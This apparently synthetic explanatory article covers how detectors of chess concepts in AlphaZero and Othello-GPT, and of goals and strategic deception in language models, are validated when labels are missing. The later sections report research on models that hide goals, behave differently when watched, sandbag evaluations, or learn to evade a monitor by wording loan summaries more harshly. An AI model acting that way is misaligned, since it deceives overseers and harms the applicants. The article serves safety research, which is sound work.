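# Testing detectors of strategic concepts in games and of goals in language models when nothing defines the right answer

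## What game rules define, what they leave undefined, and how detectors are scored

In research on neural networks, a detector is any method that takes a system's internals or outputs and returns a verdict on whether some concept, goal or intention is present. For example, a detector might take the internal state of a chess program and return "White has the initiative", or take the internal state of a language model and return "this answer is an attempt to deceive". A detector can be tested by running it on cases whose right answers are already known and counting its mistakes. Those answers are the ground truth, meaning labels that are correct independently of the detector. Ground truth is easy to obtain for many properties of a chess position, but nobody has a definition that settles which cases count as having the initiative or intending to deceive, so testers can't count a detector's mistakes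 on them.

### One chess position

The King's Gambit begins 1.e4 e5 2.f4 exf4. Each side moves the pawn in front of its king two squares, White offers a second pawn beside the first, and Black takes it. White is to move. A short program that contains only the rules can determine that White's king is not in check, that White has 29 legal moves and that Black has eight pawns to White's seven. These are rule-defined properties, meaning features of a position that a program can compute from the rules. Each has one correct value, so two correct programs will always give the same answer.

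The rules also determine who wins with perfect play, but finding out requires working through the possible continuations, which is feasible with a handful of pieces but not with 31. An endgame tablebase is a database that programmers build backwards from checkmate. It lists whether each arrangement of a given set of pieces is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, and how many moves the result takes. Complete tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including kings. If this game comes down to king and pawn against king, a tablebase can show whether the side with the pawn wins. That label is solver-defined, and it is as trustworthy as a rule-defined one for positions the solver covers.

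Players looking at the gambit would mostly want to discuss whether White has compensation or the initiative. Compensation here means quick development and attacking chances that make up for the lost pawn. The initiative belongs to the player whose threats the opponent must answer. White can build a broad pawn centre, but Black has a queen check on h4 available, and players have argued about this opening for centuries. A tablebase for the full board would not settle the question. If it listed the position as a draw, White might have full compensation, or Black might have an advantage slightly too small to win.

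The rules also don't define a "bad" bishop, one that its own side's pawns shut in, although a program can count pawns. White's bishop on c1 has no legal moves, and three white pawns stand on squares of its colour. The bishop on f1 has five legal moves, and four white pawns stand on squares of its colour. The f1 bishop is therefore worse by pawn count but better by mobility. Most players would call neither bishop bad, because one move of the d-pawn opens the c1 bishop's path to the black pawn on f4. A program could compute a formula that weighs pawns against mobility, but whoever chose the formula would already have made the judgment that the label was supposed to supply. Initiative, compensation and the bad bishop are strategic concepts, which are ideas that players use to judge positions or plans and that the rules do not define.

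### Inside an AlphaZero-type program

Much of the research on concepts in game-playing networks concerns AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe its two parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network takes an encoding of the position, $z^0$, and outputs two things:

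$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(z^0)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy, a probability for each possible next move, $v$ is the value, an estimate of how the game will end, and $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters. Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs. It simulates lines of play from the current position, favouring moves with a high policy probability, and uses the network's value to evaluate the positions it reaches. It returns more often to the first moves whose lines turn out well. In the runs McGrath and colleagues studied, the program completed 800 simulations before each move of self-play. Training then adjusts the policy towards the moves the search tried most often and the value towards the actual result of the game.

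This procedure includes no reference to check, bishops or the initiative. If the network encodes any of them, it must do so in the numbers it computes between input and output. A position passes through 20 blocks in turn, and each block produces 16,384 numbers, called the activations of that layer. McGrath and colleagues examined only these activations, so they could not detect anything that AlphaZero works out by searching but the network itself does not encode.

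### Training and scoring a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations to predict a label. Take the bishop pair, which a side has when it owns both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop. McGrath and colleagues drew positions from 100,000 recorded human games and removed the duplicates. A program wrote 1 or 0 beside each position. They ran the positions through AlphaZero's network, stored the activations $z$ at a given layer, and fitted

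$$g(z) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot z + b)$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A penalty on the weights drives most of them to zero, which keeps the probe from working out complicated relationships of its own. For yes-or-no concepts the team used equal numbers of positive and negative positions, and it scored every probe on positions that had played no part in the fitting.

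The probe's weights also define a direction in activation space, and moving the activations along that direction raises the probe's output. A direction that researchers take to represent a concept is called a concept vector. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concept vectors in AlphaZero that match no existing human label, so they needed another way to tell a real concept from a meaningless direction.

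Suppose now that a probe for "the king is in check" goes through 1,000 held-out positions (the figures here are made up for illustration):

| | Probe's verdict: check | Probe's verdict: no check |
|---|---|---|
| King in check (500 positions) | 450 | 50 |
| King not in check (500 positions) | 25 | 475 |

The detection rate is the share of positive cases that the probe flags, 450 out of 500, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases that it flags, 25 out of 500, or 5%. Half the positions in the test set were checks, but checks are rarer in real games, so a larger share of the probe's alarms would be false there. If one position in twenty is a check, 1,000 positions contain 50 checks, of which the probe flags 45, and 950 other positions, of which it flags about 48. More than half of its alarms are false. The probe's raw output is a number, and the tester chooses the cut-off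 above which it counts as a yes. A stricter cut-off lowers both rates. The AUROC is a common summary that doesn't require a cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, and it equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

A probe can also score well when the network hasn't learned the concept. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, to see what the network's layers had added, and also trained probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used a different control for the board game Hex, where players try to connect opposite edges of the board. They moved every cell of each test board to a new place by a fixed scheme, which preserves the information but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. They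 then counted only how much more accurate a probe was on the original boards than the same kind of probe was on the scrambled ones.

Low scores also need interpreting, and the interpretation depends heavily on where the label came from. AlphaZero's probes did badly on the number of pawns on a bishop's colour, the countable part of the "bad" bishop. A program had computed that label, so the label was not the problem. Either the network does not encode the count in a form that a linear probe can read, or the penalty on the probe's weights hides it, as McGrath and colleagues suspect for pawn concepts generally. For "threats", they used scores from the chess engine Stockfish, a choice they call arbitrary. A probe for threats may also do poorly because the network registers the same threats as Stockfish but weighs them differently. The score alone cannot distinguish this from a failure of the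 probe.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of validation against rule-defined labels is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) describe in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained it on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The model received only the list of moves, each treated as a word, without the board or the rules. Even so, its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the model's activations encoded the board. They chose the board state as their target because a program can compute it from the moves.

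Linear probes that classified each tile as black, white or empty were wrong on more than 20% of tiles at every layer of the network, not much better than the 27 to 29% for the same probes on an untrained network. Probes with one additional layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network.

A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the activations in mid-computation until the probe's output showed a board with one tile changed. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The rules supplied the right answers at this step too, even for boards that no legal game can reach. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 without the intervention. On another 1,000 boards, all unreachable, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

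The original tile labels were indisputably correct, but they turned out to be the wrong ones to use. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the tiles for the same model from the point of view of the player to move: mine, yours or empty. The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Adding the resulting concept vectors to the activations changed the predicted moves as intended, with 0.10 errors per case against 2.72. Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in the game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, so its predictions cannot rely on the board representation alone. Later work supports the main finding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tried seven other language models and presents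 its results as more direct evidence for an internal board, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites a replication in a single-layer network.

In Hex, such labels can cover some strategic concepts. Hex players teach beginners the "bridge", a pattern in which two pieces can connect in two separate ways, so that if the opponent blocks one, the player takes the other. Once players have agreed on the pattern, a program can place it on a board, and Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each of nine such concepts. They also built positions in which the right reply wins and any other reply loses, to check that AlphaZero could use the pattern as well as encode it. Nobody has defined the initiative as a pattern of this kind.

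### Goals and deceptive intent in language models

The corresponding task for language models is to tell from a model's internals what it is trying to bring about. A goal here is an outcome that people describe a system as pursuing when they explain and predict its behavior. Researchers worry most about strategic deception, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another in order to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes honest mistakes and made-up facts. A capable model that could tell when it was being tested might behave well during safety evaluations and differently after release, or underperform on purpose when developers measure its dangerous abilities. Its answers in the test would look like an honest model's, so many researchers hope to find the difference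 in the activations. Developers could run a working detector during evaluations or in deployment, or use it in training.

Researchers can fit a deception probe the same way they fit a probe for check, and the activations are easy to record. But they lack true labels, because labeling an answer as deceptive requires a claim about what the model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues discuss a test prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent at a hidden facility, who has an incident to keep quiet when the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were. The benchmark that the prompt comes from would mark this answer dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But Gemini also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, and writing a liar's dialogue in a story doesn't deceive anyone. No program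 can compute whether this was strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues think the answer is unclear.

Published detectors still come with scores. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. With the cut-off set for a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the positive cases; at 1%, it caught 18.9%. A high AUROC can therefore accompany a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. The labels record judgments of falsification, so the percentages measure agreement with those judgments. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the recorded actions of Gemini agents, so the probe had no access to the agents' internal states.

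One way to label a model's answers as honest or deceptive is to establish its belief separately. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a test that asks a model a multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting, keeps the question only if all ten answers agree, then adds a hint that pushes the model towards another answer. If the model switches, the new answer counts as deceptive. This assumes that the hint did not change the model's belief. Smith and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt that assumption. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to give up that identity under questioning, and they think this is better described as a changed belief than as a lie.

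Even a correct label may fail to identify what a probe has found. Researchers often fit "truth" probes on examples in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that in such examples the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so a truth probe and a "prescribed answer" probe fit the data equally well. In a two-answer task where the model is supposed to deceive, the prescribed answer is always the false one, and a probe of the prescribed answer scores below chance as a detector of truth. The same problem could have arisen with Othello-GPT. If Nanda and colleagues had fitted their probes only on positions with Black to move, "black" and "mine" would have been the same label, and a "black" probe could have failed once White was to move. They could have discovered the error because a program gave them the colour of every disc at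 every turn, whereas nobody can supply a language model's intentions in that way.

Researchers have used four substitutes for the missing labels. They ask experts, such as strong chess players or trained readers of transcripts, to label the cases, and they score the detector against those labels. They measure teachability, which is how much examples picked out by a claimed concept improve a learner on new cases of it. They use behavioural prediction, judging an attributed concept or goal by how well it forecasts what the system does, especially in new situations. They also build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour that serves as an implanted ground truth.

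## Deciding what is missing: a definition, access to the fact, or the fact itself

Labels can be missing for three reasons. A definition is missing when people use one word for several things and have never chosen between them. Access is missing when a definite answer exists but nobody can obtain it. The fact itself is missing when there is no answer to find, however much anyone learns about the case. A tester who confuses these reasons will misread the detector's score, so the reason is worth identifying before choosing among expert labels, teachability, prediction and model organisms.

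### Four questions, in order

The tester asks the following about the target and stops at the first yes:

1. Can a program compute the label from the rules, or from a record of what the system did?
2. Can a solver, or the way things turn out, settle it?
3. Is there a fact that nobody can currently reach?
4. Could two competent judges with all the relevant information differ, with neither of them wrong?

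To check whether an unreachable fact exists, a tester can try to describe an observation or computation, however impractical, that would settle the label. A tablebase for the full board would settle who wins the King's Gambit with perfect play, so only access is missing there. Nobody can describe a comparable computation for who has the initiative. Two masters who disagree about it may be using the word differently, in which case a shared definition would end the dispute. If they agree on the definition and still weigh the same threats differently, there may be no further fact about the position that makes one of them right.

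Even when a program can compute a label, someone has to choose what it computes. McGrath and colleagues wrote programs for 116 chess concepts. Their definition of a passed pawn, a pawn with no opposing pawn to stop it from reaching the last rank, leaves little room for dispute. But their printed description of doubled pawns requires only "one or more" pawns of a colour on a file, presumably a slip for two or more. A program that followed it literally would return yes for almost every position.

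Material, the total value of a side's pieces, has two definitions in the same study. The plain version counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Stockfish's version varies the values with the phase of the game and adds terms for the position. In the trained AlphaZero network, probes for the plain difference in material grew more accurate in deeper layers, while probes for Stockfish's version peaked at an early layer and fell sharply after it. Whether the late layers encode "material" therefore depends on which definition is used.

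Stockfish also computes king safety from the pieces attacking squares around the king, the pawns sheltering it and various penalties. It always returns a number, but its designers chose the weights. McGrath and colleagues point out that other engines, and other versions of Stockfish, would give different numbers, and that no grandmaster's assessment is equivalent to Stockfish's. A king-safety probe's score therefore measures its agreement with Stockfish 8.

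The pattern of a probe's errors can show that two sound evaluations differ. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe's estimate was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches through a sequence of captures before it applies its evaluation, so the evaluation doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's network does need to account for it, because AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange. Each evaluation suits its own search, and neither is wrong. McGrath and colleagues call this a "difference of opinion", though they expect most errors to be plain failures of the probe.

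The table applies the questions to eleven targets.

| Target | What could settle it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The king is in check | A program that applies the rules | Nothing |
| White has a passed pawn | A program, once someone has written the definition | Nothing |
| White wins this ending with seven pieces | A tablebase | Nothing |
| White wins the King's Gambit with perfect play | A tablebase far larger than anyone can build | Access |
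| White's king is safe | Agreement on which dangers count, and for how much | A definition |
| White has the initiative | Expert judgment, which may stay divided | A definition and, in close cases, the fact |
| The model outputs X on trigger Y | Running the model, many times if its outputs vary | Nothing |
| The model's answer is false | Checking the answer against the world | Nothing, where the question has a known answer |
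| The model believes P | Its answers and actions across many contexts | A definition, and access if the model hides the belief |
| The model intends to deceive | Its beliefs, its goals, and what it would do if its target believed something else | A definition, access, or both |
| The model has goal G | Its choices in new situations, or a state inside it | Access or the fact, depending on what a goal is |

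The last three targets are hard partly because they depend on one another. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which an observer who knows two can guess the third. If a hungry dog walks past unattended food, for example, it probably hasn't noticed the food. Observers can infer this because they are fairly sure what animals want. With a language model, they see only the actions and have to guess both the beliefs and the desires. Smith and colleagues identify three ways this undermines the labels in existing deception tests.

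### Strategic or conditioned deception

Smith and colleagues adapt a ranking of kinds of deception from a 1986 book on deception in animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, which it can't change. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but only when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, and only the bluff is strategic deception.

Some cases are harder to classify than the opossum or the poker player. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may intend its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that suggests a learned habit.

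Language models raise the same difficulty. Researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice. This behaviour is easy to check, but Smith and colleagues think the model is probably executing a trained response and not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. A second case is less clear. Other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, and a second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this concealment each time or acquired a reflex for harsher wording. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a reflex, because the training environment was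 so narrow, but they say further investigation would be needed to tell.

A tester could tell the model that no monitor will read the summary and see whether nationality reappears. Smith and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind, which change what the model believes and measure how its actions change. These experiments matter for scoring because a detector built for strategic deception might be correct not to flag the Alice model, but a test set that labelled the model deceptive would count that as a miss.

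### Role-play and the MASK prompts

MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to say false things, and the AI company xAI uses it in its risk management framework. The secret service agent who reassures the President comes from MASK. To test whether models treat such scenarios as real, Smith and colleagues showed them MASK's system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation, and asked whether they would be likely to meet such a prompt in deployment. For comparison, they used system prompts that real developers had written. Every model except Gemma, a smaller Google model, judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. Larger and newer models generally judged them least plausible.

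A yes-or-no question about whether a prompt is realistic may itself suggest that it isn't, so Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro a less leading question, which was what job the prompt's writer most probably has. Gemini very often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom did for the real ones. This is better evidence, but it doesn't establish that Gemini considers who wrote a prompt when nobody asks. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and rely partly on the novelistic touches that Gemini added to its answers unprompted.

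A false answer can have innocent explanations other than role-play. In an early version of another dataset, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, claims that the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was compromising between refusing the request and obeying the format, because a model that meant to trick the user would be unlikely to say so. They acknowledge that Gemma may instead have tried to deceive the user and failed to suppress the explanation.

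Some of MASK's labels are doubtful for a simpler reason: the benchmark checks each answer against one key statement. In one scenario, the key statement is that a church's staff know about rodents. The church's assistant admits this, but makes up a pest control service and claims falsely that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK doesn't count this as a lie. Smith and colleagues asked a language model to judge the whole transcript, and it did count it as a lie. When they read such cases themselves, they often agreed with the model. The transcript contains all the relevant facts, so only an agreed definition of a dishonest answer is missing.

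### Prompts that change beliefs

Many tests establish what a model believes in a neutral setting, add pressure, and count any contradiction as a lie. The Qwen experiment shows how this can go wrong. The system prompt gave Gemini the name Qwen in wording that an ordinary product might use. Gemini went back to its own name only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or after prompts that resembled jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's training).

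To test whether Gemini was simply obeying its instructions, Smith and colleagues told it to "pretend" to be Qwen. The message "You can stop roleplaying now" was then enough to restore its original identity, as it almost always was after a MASK prompt. Obviously fictional characters and political figures didn't produce the lasting effect either. All four models in the plausibility test rated the Qwen prompts as far more realistic than MASK's. Smith and colleagues call the result a changed belief because of these contrasts.

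The experiment separates open pretence from everything else, but it doesn't fully separate belief from obedience, because a model that took the system prompt as a company's instruction about how to present its product would also have no role-play to stop. The contrast with "pretend" still shows that a tester needs to recheck a label from a neutral setting before using it elsewhere.

There is similar evidence from inside a model. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They included questions asked after an announcement that it was "opposite day", so that the probe would not just learn which answer the situation called for. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, their summary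 measure is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[ \phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-) \right]$$

where $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $i$ and $a_i^-$ the non-factual one. A positive margin means that the probe ranks factual answers higher overall.

They then replayed existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part. One was about the model's consciousness, and in another the model came to describe itself as a god while discussing chakras. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic, meaning that the probe now ranked the false answers as more factual. Gemma's own accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. In a script where two models argued for and against their own consciousness, the margin rose and fell depending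 on which one was speaking. A science-fiction story, presented as fiction, had much less effect.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these swings as role-play rather than changes in belief, while Smith and colleagues interpret the Qwen result the opposite way. The experiments differ, but both found that openly asking a model to pretend affects it less than placing it in a role without saying so, and neither study rules out the other's interpretation. Lampinen and colleagues also tested only a few conversations and can't rule out that asking a question changes the role the model is playing. Under either interpretation, the result is a problem for anyone validating a probe, because a direction that tracked the truth at the start of a conversation may track its opposite by the end.

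### Realist and interpretive views

Whether Gemini believed that it was Qwen depends partly on what a belief is. On the realist view, beliefs and goals are states inside the system that cause its behaviour. Some philosophers say that believing a proposition requires an internal structure that expresses it. If the realist view is right, a detector has something definite to find, and the tester lacks only access to it.

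Smith and colleagues prefer philosopher Daniel Dennett's interpretive view, in which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. An explicit internal representation may be sufficient for a belief, but it isn't necessary. This view still allows for hidden goals, because the predictions cover situations that haven't arisen yet. If a model behaves well only while someone is watching, attributing a hidden goal to it would improve predictions of what it does unwatched.

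The two views disagree when different attributions give the same predictions. Smith and colleagues describe a man who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. He might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. Several of these beliefs would explain everything he says and does, and there may be no deeper fact about which one he holds. A realist would expect one of them to be correct. On the interpretive view, a detector used to choose between them would not be measuring anything.

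*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measurements describe how well a modelling framework fits a system. In the paper's example, a mouse running towards cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Experimenters can rule out some answers by swapping the cheese, but a more detailed description of the goal is always available. A label such as "has goal G" therefore needs to specify how detailed the description of G is.

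They also raise two objections to looking for goals inside a system. First, different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a detector fitted to one mechanism could miss the others. Second, part of a goal may lie in the environment. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may reliably find cheese without representing cheese.

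To support the first objection, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probes for goals in language models, because those probes typically read the activations of a single network as it processes different inputs, whereas these classifiers had to compare the weights of many separately trained networks. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that the choice of classifier may explain the failure.

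A purely behavioural approach also has problems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, and that a system with unwanted goals may behave well when that serves them. It therefore combines tests of behaviour with probes of the agent's internal representations. A tester can use both methods without choosing between the realist and interpretive views, but still has to say which view the final claim assumes. If a probe indicates a goal that no behaviour has yet confirmed, a realist can treat this as a possible discovery, while on the interpretive view it is an untested prediction.

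### How far the two problems are alike

The reasoning that links chess concepts to the goals of language models can be laid out as an argument:

1. Measuring a detector's accuracy requires labels that are correct independently of the detector.
2. No program or solver supplies such labels for strategic concepts, or for goals and deceptive intent.
3. In both cases people use the terms because they help to explain and predict what a player or a system does.
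4. So a way of validating detectors that works for strategic concepts should also work for goals.

The premises are reasonable, but the conclusion follows only if the labels are missing for the same reasons in both cases, and several differences suggest they are not.

Games have results, which provide an outside check on whether a concept is useful even when nobody can define it. McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value output from the difference in the number of each kind of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled close to the piece values that players teach beginners. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so this result independently supports those piece values. Deceptive intent has no such outside check, but Smith and colleagues propose using a game to provide one. Two equally capable models would play a game that rewards lying, and only one of them would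 have a lie detector. If that model won clearly more than half the games, the detector would be supplying useful information, and nobody would have had to label any lies. However, in Werewolf, where some players secretly have a hostile role, a detector could succeed by recognising the role instead of the lies. Current models may also struggle to lie without a private scratchpad, and an opponent who could read the scratchpad would need no detector.

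Chess players also learn terms like "initiative" from the same games and commentaries, and they lose games when they judge badly. People have long experience attributing goals to one another and to animals, but they rely on knowing roughly what the other party wants. Researchers still disagree about what language models want, if anything.

A concept such as the initiative describes a position, which judges can examine without looking inside the network, whereas a goal describes the system itself, so the tester has no separate object to label. Even perfect labels for positions would not guarantee that a detector has anything to find inside the program. Smith and colleagues give the example of a discovered attack, in which one piece moves to open another's line of attack. A chess program might play such moves often because its search keeps finding them, without having any internal feature for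 discovered attacks. Deceptive behaviour is similar in this respect, because it could also form a regular pattern without a shared internal cause.

A chess position also hides nothing, whereas a model might hide what it believes. Testers can often establish a model's belief by asking the same question in several ways and checking that the answers agree. This works least well when the model is keeping up a lie, which is the case a deception detector is meant for. With people, the best evidence of a lie is often an action that contradicts what they said. A model that only converses takes no separate actions, so when it contradicts itself, there may be no way to tell which statement reflects its belief. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that write code or use software tools, because such agents can act against their own words.

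Finally, a position keeps its label whatever anyone says about it, while a model's apparent beliefs can change within one conversation.

Most of these differences make the chess problem easier. If a validation method fails on strategic concepts, that is a good reason to doubt it for goals, but success on strategic concepts does not show that it would work on a system that shifts with context or conceals things. Language models are easier to test in some ways. They can answer questions, many write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a tester can change one sentence of a prompt and rerun the same model.

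## Labelling by expert judgment

When no program can compute a label, a tester can ask people who use the term well to supply it. The tester can then check whether a detector agrees with those labels, but what agreement shows depends on how the judges produced them.

### From judges to a score

Suppose someone has built a detector for the initiative. The tester chooses judges, perhaps two or three masters who had no part in building it. The tester then defines the initiative as fully as possible in written instructions, including whether one harmless check counts as a threat, and allows the answer "unclear". Each judge labels the same positions alone, without seeing the other judges' labels or the detector's output. If they saw that output, their labels would no longer be independent of the detector.

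Next the tester measures how far the judges agree, with a correction for chance, which matters most when a concept is rare. Imagine that two masters label 200 positions and each finds the initiative in 25 of them. They both say yes to 10 positions and both say no to 160, so they agree on 85%. But two judges who each said yes to 25 positions at random would already agree on about 78%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, counts only the agreement beyond that level:

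$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. For the two masters it is about 0.31, a much weaker result than their 85% agreement suggests.

McGrath and colleagues report a score of the same kind for AlphaZero's yes-or-no concepts. Because guessing is right half the time on their balanced test sets, they rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0. A probe that is right on 90% of positions therefore scores 0.8.

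If kappa is low, the tester needs to examine the positions on which the masters disagree. For example, if they split whenever a player can answer a threat with a bigger one, the instructions didn't cover that case, and the tester can revise them and start again with fresh positions. If the masters agree on the definition and still split, there may be no right answer for those positions. A majority vote would hide that, so it is better to report them separately. The tester scores the detector after this work is done. A detector that agrees with each master as often as the masters agree with each other has done about as well as these labels can show.

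### An engine's formula as one codified opinion

Collecting expert labels is slow, but a chess engine can supply hundreds of thousands of them because its designers have already written their judgments as formulas. McGrath and colleagues used the total score from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and its named terms, including mobility, king safety, threats and space. Most terms give one number for White and one for Black, and the difference between them goes into the total. They chose version 8 so they could compare their results with an earlier analysis of AlphaZero's play.

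Such a formula gives the same position the same number every time, so the tester can't look for disagreements to find unreliable labels, as they could with several judges.

Because these labels are numbers, McGrath and colleagues scored the probes with $r^2$, which equals 1 for a probe that predicts every value exactly and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average. Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps, $r^2$ for Stockfish's total score was above 0.75 after ten blocks of the network. It was very low early in training and began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar results. AlphaZero learned only from its own games, so the agreement did not come from copying Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues see no clear $r^2$ threshold above which a concept definitely counts as present.

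They also looked more closely at the poor score for "threats". That label combines facts about the position with an opinion about how much each threat matters. Probes for some of the facts, such as whether the opponent can capture the queen or threatens mate, did well, so the network contains at least some of the information about threats. A tester can split other expert labels in the same way, separating the parts that a program can check from the weighting that only an expert can supply.

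Experts may also disagree with a program because they judge moves by a different standard. Schut and colleagues describe a position in which AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced a draw. A grandmaster agreed that the position was drawn but called the move wrong in practice, because other moves also drew and gave the opponent a chance to make a mistake. AlphaZero's training assumes an equally strong opponent, so it does not favour those moves. Anyone labelling a "best move" needs to specify which standard they are using.

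### Three accuracies at layer 19

Schut and colleagues tested their method for finding concept vectors on concepts that already had labels. For each concept, they looked for a vector that scores positive examples higher than negative ones, then counted how often it did so on held-out examples. A random vector would be right in about half of these comparisons. The figures below are for layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into its policy and value parts.

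| Labels | Accuracy | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | 0.99 | Positions that contain a given piece | Positions with that piece removed |
| Strategic Test Suite | 0.92 | Lines AlphaZero chose in puzzles on a theme | Lines AlphaZero rated clearly worse in the same puzzles |
| Stockfish concepts | 0.76 | The 5% of positions with the highest Stockfish value | The other 95% |

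The rules define the piece labels completely, so the 0.99 mainly confirms that the method works. The 0.92 measures agreement with AlphaZero's search rather than with experts. Experts wrote the Strategic Test Suite, a set of puzzles grouped by themes such as open files and knight outposts, but AlphaZero's search determined which line counted as positive. A vector that tracked only how highly AlphaZero rated a line would therefore pass for every theme. A tester could check for this by trying the open-files vector on the knight-outpost puzzles. If it separated the lines equally well there, its score would be no evidence that it represents open files in particular.

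The breakdown by theme also doesn't match the headline figure. The 14 themes average about 0.99 at layer 19, and the difference is too large to be due to rounding.

Schut and colleagues did use the experts' answers in a further experiment. Each puzzle comes with a list of solution moves, and they counted how often AlphaZero's preferred move was on the list before and after they shifted its activations towards the vector for the puzzle's theme. The shift could raise the count, and vectors with higher test accuracy raised it more. This is evidence that the vectors affect AlphaZero's choices, though a vector for good lines in general might have the same effect.

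The 0.76 for Stockfish concepts has several possible causes, which the results for individual terms help to separate. Terms for one side, such as White's mobility, average about 0.84, whereas differences between White and Black average only about 0.64. One possible reason is the point of view, as with the Othello tiles. AlphaZero's network receives the board from the perspective of the player to move, so "White minus Black" means "mine minus yours" on White's turns and the reverse on Black's. If the labels were always from White's perspective, relabelling them for the player to move should raise the score.

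Some of the labels may also be meaningless. Six terms, the endgame values for queens and for space, have exactly the same accuracies at all four layers tested, between 0.3 and 0.4. Stockfish probably gives nearly every position the same value on these terms, so the "top 5%" would be an arbitrary selection with no concept to detect. Excluding these six terms raises the average to 0.79. Another term, White's king safety with the middlegame and endgame values blended, scores 0.0 at layer 19 and 1.0 at the other three layers, which looks more like an error in fitting or reporting than a property of AlphaZero.

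The cut-off is also a problem because it labels a position just outside the top 5% for king safety as lacking it, the same label it gives the position with the most exposed king in the set. AlphaZero might order the positions near the boundary differently from Stockfish and still represent king safety well.

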